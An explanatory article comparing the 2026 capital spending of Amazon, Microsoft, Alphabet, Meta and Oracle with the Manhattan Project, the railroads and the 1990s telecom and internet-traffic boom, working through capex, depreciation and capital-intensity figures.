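# Historical comparisons for Big Tech's 2026 AI capital spending

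## What did commentators compare Big Tech's AI spending with in spring 2026?

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company) run some of the world's largest data centres, so the industry calls them hyperscalers. They use the buildings, and the servers and chips inside, partly to train and run artificial intelligence. Money spent on long-lived assets like these is capital expenditure, or capex. Goldman (2026) reports in *Big Tech will spend nearly $700 billion on AI this year* that the four companies' capex was just over $200 billion in 2024 and about $410 billion in 2025, and could pass $700 billion in 2026. Sums this large are hard to picture, and in spring 2026 journalists looked for historical comparisons.

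Karen Weise of the New York Times compared the spending with the Manhattan Project in "A.I. Spending Sets a Record, With No End in Sight", published on 29 April 2026. Weise added up the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had just reported for January to March. The total was $130.65 billion, 71% more than a year earlier and more than three times the cost of developing the atomic bomb. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reproduced the article's figures of $43 billion for Amazon, $36 billion for Google, $31.9 billion for Microsoft and $19.8 billion for Meta. Tech Brew's *Big tech's AI spending problem is getting bigger* (2026) repeated the comparison a day after Weise's article and added the words "inflation-adjusted", which Weise's sentence lacks. A blog post, *capital intensive industries* (2026), also quoted the comparison in May.

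The Economist made the other comparison, with earlier investment booms, in its business column, Schumpeter, on 13 May 2026. The columnist added Oracle to the four companies and put the five's 2026 capex at about $800 billion, or around 40% of their revenue. That is a higher share than the oil industry reached in the shale boom of the 2010s or the telecoms industry in the dot-com bubble of the 1990s. The blog gulzar05 (2026) repeated the claim within a week.

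Weise compared dollar amounts, which shows little beyond the size of the spending, because the Manhattan Project had no customers and never had to earn its money back. The Economist compared capital intensity, which is capex divided by revenue over the same period, and chose two industries that did have to earn their money back. Its comparison is therefore more relevant to whether the companies are building too much.

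A third precedent was the American railroads, which went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. Liaquat Ahamed made the comparison in Fortune (2026) in June. Railroad spending peaked at nearly 5% of GDP in the early 1870s. On Microsoft's (2026) July earnings call, chief executive Satya Nadella told analysts that "all of us are reading this 1873", a title that matches the year of the railroad crash.

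### A $100 server in two sets of accounts

The Economist's argument depends on the difference between profit and cash. For example, a firm might pay $100 in cash for a server on the first day of the year and expect to use it for five years, its useful life. (*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that Alphabet told investors its servers generally have useful lives of six years and its data centres seven to 40.) The firm rents the server to customers and takes in $60 a year after electricity and other running costs, ignoring tax.

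In the cash flow statement, the $60 is operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it pays for capex. The whole $100 of capex is counted in the first year. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex, so it is minus $40 in the first year and plus $60 in each year after that.

Accountants spread the $100 across the profit statements for the asset's useful life, at $20 a year. This yearly charge is called depreciation, and it leaves a steady profit of $40 a year.

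| | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 5 | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $60 | $60 | $300 |
| Capex | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Free cash flow | –$40 | $60 | $200 |
| Depreciation | $20 | $20 | $100 |
| Profit | $40 | $40 | $200 |

For a single server, the two statements show the same total cost over five years and differ only in timing. The timing matters much more for a firm that keeps buying. If the firm buys one $100 server every year, its depreciation charge starts at $20, rises by $20 a year, and matches its yearly capex only in year five. If it buys more each year than the year before, depreciation stays below capex for as long as the growth lasts.

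### The Economist's argument

The Schumpeter columnist begins with the cloud companies' profits, which are rising while their free cash flow falls. This can happen because capital spending reduces profits only gradually, through depreciation. An investor who watches profits sees a boom, but most of the spending behind it has yet to be deducted.

According to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), the company generated $45.8 billion of operating cash flow in the first quarter and spent $35.7 billion on capex, leaving $10.1 billion of free cash flow. Net income rose 81% to $62.6 billion. Slow depreciation explains only part of the gap between free cash flow and net income, because Alphabet also recorded $37.7 billion of other income, mainly paper gains on its stakes in private companies. The finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, warned that depreciation would keep weighing on profits.

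The Economist's columnist then considers three reassurances that investors give one another, and finds none of them satisfactory: the companies have ample cash flow, they are still buying back their own shares, and those shares are not expensive.

The columnist expected three of the companies to have at least one quarter of negative cash flow in 2026 and Alphabet to "only just scrape above" zero. This was slightly too optimistic about Alphabet. Fitzgerald found that Amazon, Meta and Alphabet all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, while Microsoft's stayed positive. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion, partly because of a European Commission fine and a bill for chip inventory. The four companies' combined free cash flow over twelve months was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

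Buybacks are weak evidence of health for a similar reason. A company that no longer generates spare cash can keep paying shareholders by drawing on savings or borrowing. Alphabet's board raised the quarterly dividend by 5% in April, two quarters before free cash flow went negative. Microsoft, by contrast, returned $10.2 billion to shareholders from January to March out of $15.8 billion of free cash flow.

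Valuations are usually measured by dividing a share's price by the company's profit per share. If profit does not yet include the full cost of the servers, this ratio makes valuations look more modest than they are.

The columnist also worries that investors have begun to count backlog in place of cash. Backlog is revenue that customers have contracted to pay but the company has not yet earned. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have a combined backlog of about $2 trillion, up from $730 billion a year earlier. Most of the contracts are for computing capacity sold to developers of AI models, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic, which are themselves losing a great deal of money. The columnist concludes that the spending is unsustainable unless businesses start paying much more for AI.

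The economist Dario Perkins reached a similar view that month. In *Dario Perkins on the AI capex debate* (2026), Perkins grants that revenue has surged and that demand for computing is extremely strong, but attributes most of this to "revenue recycling", in which the hyperscalers invest in AI developers, the developers spend the money on the hyperscalers' computers, and little new money comes in from outside.

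Decent evidence points the other way. Weise reported that Anthropic's annualised sales rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in March, thanks partly to a coding tool that people outside the circle pay for. Microsoft said in July that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue over the previous fiscal year came from customers other than the leading model developers. But that figure covers revenue already earned, and Microsoft's backlog is much more concentrated. In January OpenAI alone accounted for more than 40% of its outstanding cloud contracts. The Economist's worry is about the backlog, so the broad customer base behind past revenue does not remove it.

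### Where the $725 billion total comes from

The most widely circulated total that spring was $725 billion for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026) credits the figure to the Financial Times, which compiled it from the companies' own forecasts. It is the sum of the upper ends of the forecast ranges. The lower ends add up to $695 billion, about 70% more than in 2025 and close to the "roughly $700 billion" in Weise's article.

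| 2026 capex guidance, $ billion | April | October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Microsoft | 190 | 170 |
| Alphabet | 180–190 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 125–145 | 135–145 |
| Total | 695–725 | 720–740 |

Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, but on the company's April call (Microsoft, 2026), finance chief Amy Hood gave the $190 billion explicitly for calendar year 2026, so it is comparable with the other companies' figures. The Decoder's *Big tech's AI spending balloons to $725 billion this year* (2026) quotes the 77% rise, but its table shows the total doubling from $360 billion in 2025. The table lists only $65 billion for Microsoft in 2025, apparently a fiscal-year figure set beside a calendar-year one.

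Microsoft's later cuts are also smaller than they seem. In July, Hood lowered the figure to about $175 billion but left the investment plans unchanged. Microsoft had lengthened the useful life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years, so more of its future leases will count as operating leases. Capex excludes these but includes finance leases, which accountants treat much like buying the asset with borrowed money. The change removed about $15 billion from the total without reducing the number of servers. The further cut to $170 billion in October reflected a real delay in capacity that Microsoft had expected from other suppliers, according to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

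The companies also don't all count leases the same way. Microsoft records the full value of a finance lease in capex on the day the lease starts, whereas Meta (2026) includes the principal payments. The $725 billion total therefore combines slightly different measures. This hardly matters for a sense of scale, but it is a reason not to treat the total as accurate to within a few billion dollars.

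The total also includes capital spending on things other than AI, although headlines often call it AI spending. Fortune (2026) noted that Amazon's $200 billion plan also covered robots and satellites. The research firm CreditSights estimated that about 75% of hyperscaler capex in 2026 would go to AI infrastructure, which Silicon Canals calculated as roughly $540 billion for the four companies. Some of the increase reflects higher prices. Hood attributed about $25 billion of Microsoft's $190 billion to more expensive components.

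The Economist's $800 billion is compatible with all this. Morgan Stanley forecast that the four companies plus Oracle would spend roughly $805 billion, according to Singh in *the year capex stopped fitting on the balance*. The $828 billion in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, covers the same four companies plus Elon Musk's SpaceX instead of Oracle.

### What counts as overbuilding

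People who compare AI with telecoms or shale are usually thinking of overbuilding. Goldman defines this in the everyday sense, as infrastructure that runs too far ahead of demand. Under a stricter definition, an industry has overbuilt when it has added so much capacity that the capacity cannot earn back its cost plus a normal return at the resulting prices.

Idle capacity is different from overbuilding. Suppose rivals install so many servers that the rent on the $100 server, after running costs, drops from $60 a year to $20. Even if the server is busy day and night for five years, the firm will only get its $100 back. If its investors want 10% a year, it needed about $26 a year, so the server is overbuilt even though it is never idle. A server can also sit idle without being overbuilt. If it is unused for its first year and then earns $35 a year for the next four, it returns more than 10%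 a year, so the firm was right to buy it early.

This limits what the companies' reports of shortage can prove. Hood said in April that Microsoft expected to remain short of capacity at least through 2026. That is good evidence against idle servers, but much weaker evidence of what a server will earn in 2029. In July the analyst Mark Moerdler asked how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had overbuilt. Hood answered that most of the money goes on chips with short delivery times, so the company could slow its orders. Slowing orders would keep any overbuilding from getting worse, but it would not raise the rent on servers already installed.

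Overpriced shares are a separate problem from overbuilding. Companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion of market value on 30 October 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, two days after Microsoft told investors that demand still exceeded supply. Such a fall shows that investors have changed their minds about future profits, or about what they will pay for them, and it can happen even when every data centre is full. A company can also build too much while its shares are cheap.

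## How is the 40% of revenue figure worked out?

The Schumpeter column *Big tech is sacrificing its cashflows to prop up the AI boom* (2026) does not show how the 40% was calculated. It gives only $800 billion and 40%, which together imply combined revenue of about $2 trillion.

The 40% figure is about right. Amazon (2026) reported sales of $201.9 billion for July to September. 罗 (2026) reported in *Alphabet盘后跌超9% ，三季度营收利润不及预期，云收入同比增长103%* that Alphabet took in $127.6 billion and Microsoft $92.3 billion. Meta took in $64.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). At that pace, the four companies would take in $1.95 trillion a year. Oracle expects revenue of more than $90 billion in its fiscal year to May 2027, which brings the total to about $2.04 trillion. Capex of $800 billion would be 39% of that.

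### Capital intensity by company

The same sum can be done company by company. Each cell below shows capex, then revenue, then capex as a share of revenue.

| $ billion | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 of 514 (12%) | 135 of 717 (19%) | 220 of 823 (27%) |
| Alphabet | 31 of 283 (11%) | 92 of 403 (23%) | 200 of 504 (40%) |
| Microsoft | 28 of 204 (14%) | 118 of 305 (39%) | 170 of 363 (47%) |
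| Meta | 32 of 117 (27%) | 72 of 201 (36%) | 140 of 253 (55%) |
| Oracle | 9 of 50 (17%) | 51 of 67 (76%) | 104 of 90 (115%) |
| All five | 164 of 1,168 (14%) | 468 of 1,693 (28%) | 834 of 2,033 (41%) |

The 2026 column relies on some assumptions. Capex for the first four companies is the midpoint of their October guidance. Revenue for Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta is what each would earn if the whole year grew as fast as the third quarter did (25%, 19% and 26%, respectively). Amazon's revenue is the sum of its reported sales for the first and third quarters and the midpoints of its forecasts for the second and fourth. The fourth-quarter forecast is $240 billion to $247 billion, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Oracle's fiscal year starts in June, so its row shows the fiscal years that began in 2022, 2025 and 2026. Its last two capex figures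 are Morgan Stanley's estimates of Oracle's capital intensity multiplied by Oracle's revenue forecasts.

The total of 41% is close to the columnist's figure and about three times the 2022 ratio. The ratio rose because the five companies' capex grew fivefold over the four years, while their revenue grew by about three-quarters.

Amazon pulls the average down because most of its revenue comes from selling goods. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), brought in $128.7 billion, or 18%, of the $716.9 billion that Amazon (2026) reported for 2025, but AWS does most of the investing. Fitzgerald put capex in the first quarter of 2026 at $41.5 billion for AWS and $45.8 billion for the whole company. AWS therefore spent 110% of its $37.6 billion in sales that quarter on capex, while the rest of Amazon spent about $4 billion, or 3% of its $144 billion in sales. The company-wide figure was 25%,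 which isn't representative of either business. The other four companies would together spend about 51% of their revenue on capex in 2026.

Oracle, by contrast, plans to invest more than it takes in, but it has only about 4% of the group's revenue, so including it raises the group's ratio by just three or four points. Of the four larger companies, Meta has the highest ratio, at 55%. It also had the highest in 2022, when it spent 27% of its revenue on capex. The ratios at Microsoft and Alphabet will rise by a larger factor, from less than 15% in 2022 to 40% or more in 2026.

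### What counts as capex

Journalists reported Amazon's capex for the first quarter of 2026 as anything from $43 billion to $46 billion, and none of them were wrong, because they used different definitions and rounding. Channel Dive (2026) gave $43.2 billion, the figure Amazon's finance chief used on the earnings call, and Weise's article in the New York Times rounded it to $43 billion. Fitzgerald's $45.8 billion includes finance leases. Amazon's (2026) cash flow statement for the quarter shows how to get from one number to the other, and how much higher the figure could be under a broader definition.

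| Amazon, January to March 2026 | $ billion | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Cash purchases of property and equipment, minus proceeds from sales and incentives | 43.2 | 24% |
| Cash purchases alone | 44.2 | 24% |
| Cash purchases plus new finance leases | 45.8 | 25% |
| The same, plus the rise in unpaid bills for property and equipment | 55.7 | 31% |
| The same, plus new operating leases | 61.9 | 34% |

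The first three rows differ by only about one percentage point of sales. The fourth row matters more because it shows that Amazon received almost $10 billion more property and equipment during the quarter than it paid for. Amazon pays suppliers after delivery, and those payments will be counted in cash capex in later quarters. Cash capex therefore lags behind the equipment a company receives when it is expanding this fast. The last row is probably too broad for an AI comparison, since Amazon leases warehouses and other buildings as well as data centres.

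Leases make a much bigger difference at Microsoft and Oracle. Morgan Stanley's analysts estimated in June that Microsoft's cash capex would be 33% of revenue in the fiscal year to June 2026 and 50% the year after. Including finance leases raises those figures to 44% and 64%. Oracle's rise from 76% to 101% in the first year and from 115% to 189% in the second. Oracle leases the buildings for its data centres instead of buying them, so a cash measure misses a large part of its expansion. If the table above counted Oracle's finance leases, the five-company ratio for 2026 would be 44% instead of 41%.

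A company can also change its ratio of capex to revenue without changing its plans. Microsoft decided to depreciate its data centres over a longer period, which moved about $15 billion of leases out of its 2026 capex and lowered its ratio for the year by about four percentage points.

Operating leases are even harder to track because they appear in neither the capex line nor the companies' guidance. Morgan Stanley now estimates data centre leases itself, calling them "synthetic capex". *Morgan Stanley's favorite AI stock is 92% exposed to the $1.6 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank expects $195 billion of them in 2027. *AI资本开支暗藏“租赁账单”！摩根士丹利将2027年投资额上调至1.5万亿美元* (张) attributes $57 billion of that to Oracle and $45 billion to Microsoft. Amazon and Google, which own more of their data centres, account for less than $30 billion each.

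In *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, nearing half a trillion dollars*, the research group Epoch AI tried to get round these differences by adding cash purchases to new finance leases from all five companies' regulatory filings, instead of using the companies' own capex totals. By this measure they spent nearly $500 billion in 2025, somewhat more than the $468 billion in the table. Spending had grown by about 70% a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and another year at that rate would bring it to $770 billion in 2026. Epoch noted that the companies and most analysts expected slower growth, but the October guidance, with Oracle added, is now higher than Epoch's extrapolation.

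The choice of year matters most for Microsoft and Oracle. Calendar 2026 covers the second half of Microsoft's fiscal 2026 and the first half of its fiscal 2027, and Morgan Stanley's cash ratios for those two fiscal years are 17 points apart. Microsoft's spending therefore looks much less extreme in fiscal 2026 than in calendar 2026. The same is true of Oracle, whose fiscal 2026 ended in May.

The number of companies counted matters a little less. The four that publish calendar-year guidance would spend about 38% of their revenue in 2026, and adding Oracle brings the figure to 41%.

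Counting only AI spending has the largest effect on the figure, but it is hard to do exactly. Ben Evans (2026), a technology analyst, noted in May that Amazon does not split its capex plan between AWS and logistics, although it says AWS will get the vast majority. If CreditSights is right that AI takes about 75% of hyperscaler capex, the five companies' AI spending comes to about 31% of their revenue, slightly below Morgan Stanley's figure for the telecom peak.

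Counting only AI capex would make a poor comparison, though, because the telecom figure covers all of that industry's capex, including its vans and offices. Taking non-AI spending out of the numerator should also mean taking non-AI revenue out of the denominator. That would remove most of Amazon's retail sales and much of Meta's and Google's advertising revenue, and the ratio would be far higher than 41%.

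### Morgan Stanley's series

The Economist's column doesn't include a figure for the telecom boom. The widely cited one comes from Morgan Stanley, whose analysts estimate that capital spending by communications services companies peaked at about 32% of sales during the dot-com bubble. They have forecast the same ratio for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at least twice this year. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported the February forecasts in *More intense than the Internet bubble! Tech giants gamble $2 trillion* (2026) and the June forecasts in a later article.

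| Capex as a share of sales, five companies | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February forecast, without finance leases | 34% | 39% | 37% |
| February forecast, with finance leases | 38% | 44% | 45% |
| June forecast, without finance leases | 36% | 44% | 42% |

Finance leases probably explain the gap between the June figure of 36% for 2026 and the Economist's 40%. They added four points to the 2026 ratio in February, and adding the same four points to the June forecast gives 40%. The dollar amounts fit too. On revenue of about $2.03 trillion, 36% would be $732 billion, well short of the columnist's $800 billion. FactSet, a financial data company, also estimated nearly $800 billion in July, and EconoTimes reported that this estimate included finance leases and customer prepayments. The columnist may have used other forecasts, since the column has no definition of capex.

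Morgan Stanley's analysts think a comparison with the 1990s should include finance leases, since these amount to buying on credit. They add that companies hardly used them during the internet bubble. If that is right, including them raises the modern figure considerably but barely changes the 32%, so the broader measure is fairer. The five companies exceed the telecom peak in 2026 with or without the leases.

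The five companies' ratio passed the bubble's peak only recently. For 2025 it was about 28%, below the peak, and in the summer of 2025 Morgan Stanley was still describing the AI buildout as close to the bubble's intensity but not beyond it. The change came mainly from higher capex forecasts. In the year to February, analysts raised their forecasts of the five companies' 2026 capex by more than $310 billion, but their forecasts of 2026 revenue by only about $130 billion. The Economist's columnist wrote in May that the companies' capex this year would be twice what analysts had predicted a year before. Forecasts of the ratio for 2028 therefore deserve little confidence, and Morgan Stanley raised its own by five points between February and June.

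The bank has since published larger dollar figures, but apparently no new ratio. In September its analysts put the four biggest companies' data centre capex at $917 billion in 2026 and $1.47 trillion in 2027, according to Wallstreetcn. The 2026 figure would be about 47% of the four companies' revenue. It is also at least $177 billion above their own guidance, so the analysts must be counting something the companies leave out, probably leases. Their 2025 figure, $466 billion, is about $50 billion above the companies' own totals.

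Lichtenberg reported an October estimate of about $980 billion for 2026, $1.58 trillion for 2027 and $1.8 trillion for 2028. These sums include data centre leases and spending by AI cloud providers, smaller companies that rent out AI computing. Dividing them by the hyperscalers' revenue would be wrong, because other firms do part of the spending.

Fitzgerald offers a rougher check on the 2027 forecast, predicting that the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion between them that year. Their combined revenue grew by about 18% in the year to the third quarter. If it grows by 18% again, $1 trillion would be about 44% of revenue, the same share that Morgan Stanley forecast in June for the group of five.

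### What the companies have spent so far

Nine months of accounts are now available to compare with the forecasts made in spring. According to Fitzgerald's counts, the four companies spent over $133 billion in the first quarter, about $172 billion in the second and over $210 billion in the third, for a total of over $515 billion by the end of September. Third-quarter spending was 84% higher than a year earlier.

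Capital spending came to 43% of the four companies' third-quarter revenue, up from about 28% in the same quarter of 2025. Meta spent 54% of its revenue, Microsoft about 49%, Alphabet 40% and Amazon 39%. A single quarter is an unreliable guide to the full year, particularly for Amazon, whose sales peak in the holiday season. This year Amazon also moved Prime Day, its big summer sale, from the third quarter to the second in most large countries, which reduced third-quarter revenue and raised the ratio.

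The October guidance of $720 billion to $740 billion leaves $212 billion to $232 billion for the fourth quarter when spending to date is measured on the same basis as the guidance. Subtracting the $515 billion directly gives $205 billion to $225 billion, roughly the same as in the third quarter, but this mixes two definitions. Fitzgerald's totals include Amazon's finance leases, whereas Amazon's guidance of $220 billion covers only cash capex. Amazon's cash flow statements imply that it spent about $172 billion in cash from January to September, some $7 billion less than Fitzgerald's total for the company.

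| $ billion | January to September | Third quarter | Fourth quarter implied by guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (cash only) | 172 | 76 | 48 |
| Alphabet | 132 | 51 | 63–73 |
| Microsoft | about 118 | about 45 | about 52 |
| Meta | 86 | 35 | 49–59 |
| Total | about 508 | about 207 | 212–232 |

The total is steady, but spending at individual companies is changing a lot. Alphabet has to spend at least 23% more than in the third quarter, which was already a record, and Meta at least 41% more. Fitzgerald expects a "blowout" quarter from both.

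Amazon's guidance implies the reverse. *现金流"烧穿了"！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) put its third-quarter cash capex at $75.9 billion, so Amazon would have to cut spending by more than a third in the fourth quarter to finish the year at $220 billion. That seems odd for a company that expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told investors in July that even $220 billion would not buy enough capacity to meet this year's demand, according to *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Some large payments may have fallen in the third quarter. But if Amazon spends as much in the fourth quarter as it did in the third, its total for the year will be $248 billion, its capital intensity will be 30% instead of 27%, and the four companies' total will be between $748 billion and $768 billion.

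Either way, the Economist's estimate has held up well. The four companies' guidance and roughly $100 billion from Oracle total just over $800 billion, and their revenue has grown about as fast as the 40% required.

### What capital intensity can and cannot show

Capital intensity measures a company's capital spending relative to its revenue. It is useful for comparing industries decades apart because inflation and economic growth affect both spending and revenue. A telecom company's $10 billion of spending in 1999 is hard to compare with $10 billion today, but 32% and 41% of revenue are at least in the same units.

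The ratio doesn't measure what the investment will earn. The $100 server from the earlier example adds the same amount to capex whether it later brings in $60 a year or $20. An industry can spend 40% of revenue while overbuilding or while racing to meet real demand. A low ratio isn't reassuring either, because when a boom ends and companies stop buying, the ratio drops at once, even though the surplus equipment remains and keeps pushing down prices.

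The figure also leaves out profit margins. A company that keeps half of its revenue after running costs can pay for capex equal to 40% of revenue from what it keeps, while a company that keeps a quarter has to borrow or use savings. Analysts therefore also compare capex with operating cash flow, which is a better measure of the strain the spending causes.

Growth makes the ratio harder to interpret. A data centre that a company pays for in 2026 will earn most of its revenue later, yet the ratio compares its cost with 2026 revenue. If the five companies' revenue grows by 18% next year, this year's capex will be 35% of next year's revenue. Fast-growing companies therefore tend to have high ratios even when they invest sensibly. John Dinsdale, chief analyst at Synergy Research Group, told Channel Dive in the spring that cloud revenue would "keep growing faster than capex", which would bring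 the ratio down. But according to Synergy's own figures, businesses spent about 37% more on cloud services in the first quarter than a year earlier, while the four companies' capex rose by 72%.

Higher prices can also raise the ratio, even if companies buy no more servers. Amazon raised its 2026 plan from $200 billion to about $220 billion mostly because memory chips had become more expensive, and its finance chief said the building plan had not changed. The increase added more than two percentage points to Amazon's capital intensity. The "revenue recycling" that Perkins described can mislead in the other direction, because it adds to the hyperscalers' revenue and so lowers the ratio. The combined total also counts some money twice, because Meta buys cloud services from Amazon.

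A group's ratio is an average weighted by revenue, so it mostly reflects the largest companies. The five companies' 2026 ratios have a simple average of 57% and a weighted average of 41%, and Oracle accounts for almost all of the difference. The group's ratio also excludes other firms, such as the smaller AI cloud providers that Morgan Stanley has begun to count. The 32% telecom peak has the same weakness because it combines old telephone companies, which had millions of paying customers, with new entrants that were spending more than they earned.

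## How did the telecom boom of the 1990s end in overbuilding?

Listed American telecom companies increased their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it to $49 billion by 2002. Doms reported these figures in *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, 2004) and called the industry "the poster child of overinvestment".

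| | 1995 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex, $ billion | 47 | 121 | about 91 | 49 | over 55 (estimate) |

The 2001 figure uses the 25% drop that Doms reports for listed companies. A government survey found a drop of only 7% that year, but Doms suspected that the true drop was much larger because so many carriers were going bankrupt or announcing cuts.

New York Fed economist McCarthy found in *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us* that telephone companies invested an amount equal to almost 33% of their capital stock in 2000, the highest rate since 1948. From the 1980s to the mid-1990s, the rate had stayed between 15% and 20%. Morgan Stanley's telecom peak of 32% is a share of sales, so its similarity to McCarthy's figure is a coincidence. McCarthy calculated that to justify the jump in investment, profits would have had to grow by 9%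 to 10% a year after inflation from then on, up from about 3.5%. That was a lot to expect of an industry that already served nearly every home in the country.

### New carriers and borrowed money

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone service to competition. It required the "Baby Bells", the regional companies that had inherited AT&T's local lines, to connect new competitors to their networks and lease them parts of those networks at regulated prices. In return, a Baby Bell could apply to sell long-distance service once it had opened its local market. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (2003), Couper, Hejkal and Wolman date the start of the boom to 1997 and argue that it can't be understood without these changes in regulation and the new technology that arrived with them.

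Some economists blame the Federal Communications Commission for the glut. The Cato Institute's *Who Killed Telecom* (2005) argues that the commission crowded too many firms into the market by giving them cheap access to the incumbents' networks. This explanation fits the new local carriers well, since many of them planned to lease lines from the Baby Bells, and their capex fell by nearly 80% between 2000 and 2002. But the long-haul carriers were laying their own fibre between cities and did not depend on leased local lines. Doms found that they had both the largest increase and the largest decrease in capex, so cheap access can't be the main explanation for the glut.

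The new carriers had little revenue, so they built with money from shareholders, bondholders and banks. The industry ran up more than $1 trillion of debt worldwide, according to Noam (2006). This debt made the carriers fragile because they had to pay interest while they waited for customers. A company that builds a network out of its own profits can wait a few years. The hyperscalers differ from the carriers because their operating cash flow over the past year still covered their capex.

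Equipment makers supplied some of the credit, an arrangement called vendor financing. Suppose a manufacturer lends a new carrier $100 million, and the carrier spends it all on the manufacturer's switches. The manufacturer reports $100 million of sales at once, although the only money it has received is its own. The carrier repays the loan if it finds enough customers. If it fails, the manufacturer loses both the loan and the customer, and the carrier's creditors may sell the nearly new switches to the manufacturer's other customers.

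Lucent, formerly AT&T's equipment arm, had promised customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees by the autumn of 2000, roughly a quarter of its annual sales. Its Canadian rival Nortel lent to new carriers too. Winstar, a Lucent borrower that connected office buildings by radio, filed for bankruptcy in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more. Still, $8 billion was small next to the industry's $121 billion of capex in a single year, and customers never used all of it. Such vendor financing made the boom bigger and spread the losses to suppliers, but most of the money came from elsewhere. Today's counterpart is chip suppliers' investment in the AI companies that use their chips.

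### Many firms on the same routes

Four companies had nationwide fibre networks in 1990, and ten had them by 2000. The country's fibre routes grew from 143,000 miles in 1996 to 320,000 in 2000. Much of the new fibre ran between the same cities. According to Doms, twenty long-haul firms served Chicago, twenty served Minneapolis, fifteen served Kansas City and fourteen served St. Louis. Each city had had about five in 1990.

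Companies also overbuilt inside cities. Gerena, writing for the Richmond Fed, quoted a consultant who could not drive down a major street in Washington without coming across a trench. Each company was laying fibre next to fibre that another had buried the month before. The mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on digging.

Doms explains why firms kept building networks even when they could see their rivals doing the same. A network that reaches twenty cities is worth more than two networks that reach ten each, so every entrant had a reason to build a large one. Each firm also hoped to finish first and sign up customers before its rivals. Most of the cost of a route is in the digging and the rights of way, so extra strands of fibre are cheap to add while the trench is open, but adding them later means digging again. Each of these decisions was defensible for a single firm, but ten firms made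 them at once and produced far more fibre than anyone needed.

Hogendorn (2003), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, disputes the extent of duplicate building. Carriers often swapped or leased capacity on one another's routes, so several "networks" might run through one cable. Entry looks much more moderate if we count only the miles each carrier owned. Hogendorn concludes that there was too much swapping and leasing but not too much physical building. This is a good reason to distrust counts like "twenty firms in Chicago". But the finding concerns the number of builders, and even a moderate number can lay too many strands if they all expect the same surge in traffic.

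Data centres have no close equivalent of the duplicate cable route, because a data centre can serve customers in many places, whereas a cable from Chicago to Minneapolis is useless to a customer in Dallas. AI companies can therefore find a use for a badly placed building more easily, but too many servers in one region could also push down prices in others.

### Traffic that doubled every year

During the boom, executives, journalists and government officials repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months, or every 100 days. An industry report traced the claim to a February 1997 press release from WorldCom, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003). WorldCom owned UUNET, one of the largest internet backbones (the long-distance networks that carry traffic between cities). The US Commerce Department printed the 100-day figure in April 1998. It had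 taken the figure from a software company's white paper, which credited a UUNET executive, as Odlyzko noted in *off-topic* (2010), a message to a mailing list for network engineers.

The claim had been true in 1995 and 1996. Coffman and Odlyzko, who worked at AT&T's research laboratory, estimated in *Growth of the Internet* (2001) that American backbone traffic rose from about 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 to about 1,500 at the end of 1996, as the World Wide Web spread. Before and after those two years, traffic roughly doubled each year. The paper counts any annual growth between 70% and 150% as doubling, because most carriers kept their traffic figures secret. By the end of 2000, the backbones carried between 20,000 and 35,000 terabytes a month.

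Over four years, traffic that doubles every year multiplies by 16, while traffic that doubles every 100 days multiplies by about 25,000.

Simple arithmetic was enough to check the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko took the traffic at the end of 1994 and doubled it every three months for six years. At that rate, each of 500 million internet users would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, by the end of 2000. Most of them had modems that could manage at most 28,000 bits per second, and typically used them for less than an hour a day. Yet James Crowe, the head of Level 3, a new long-haul carrier, cited the claim on a call with financial analysts in autumn 2000 as proof that the supply of fibre could not meet demand within the next few years.

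Part of the trouble was that people confused capacity with traffic. In another message on the same list, Odlyzko wrote that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network, which a company can double whenever it is willing to pay for it. Listeners thought they meant how much people were using the internet.

Many people also believed that users would quickly fill any new capacity. Britain's academic network, JANET, seemed to prove this in 1998, when it doubled the capacity of its link to America and announced that usage of the new capacity had been "brisk". Coffman and Odlyzko found in the daily statistics that traffic had risen by less than a third. The link went from nearly 60% full on a typical weekday to about 35% full.

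In *What caused the telecom crash*, Odlyzko identified a second mistake, which was to apply the internet's supposed growth rate to the whole network. At the end of 1997, the internet used only a tenth of the country's long-distance bandwidth. Telephone calls and companies' private data lines used the rest and were growing much more slowly. The last column below shows each part projected four years ahead at its own growth rate.

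| | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size at end of 2001 (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Private lines and other business data | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Voice | 45% | 10% | 66 |
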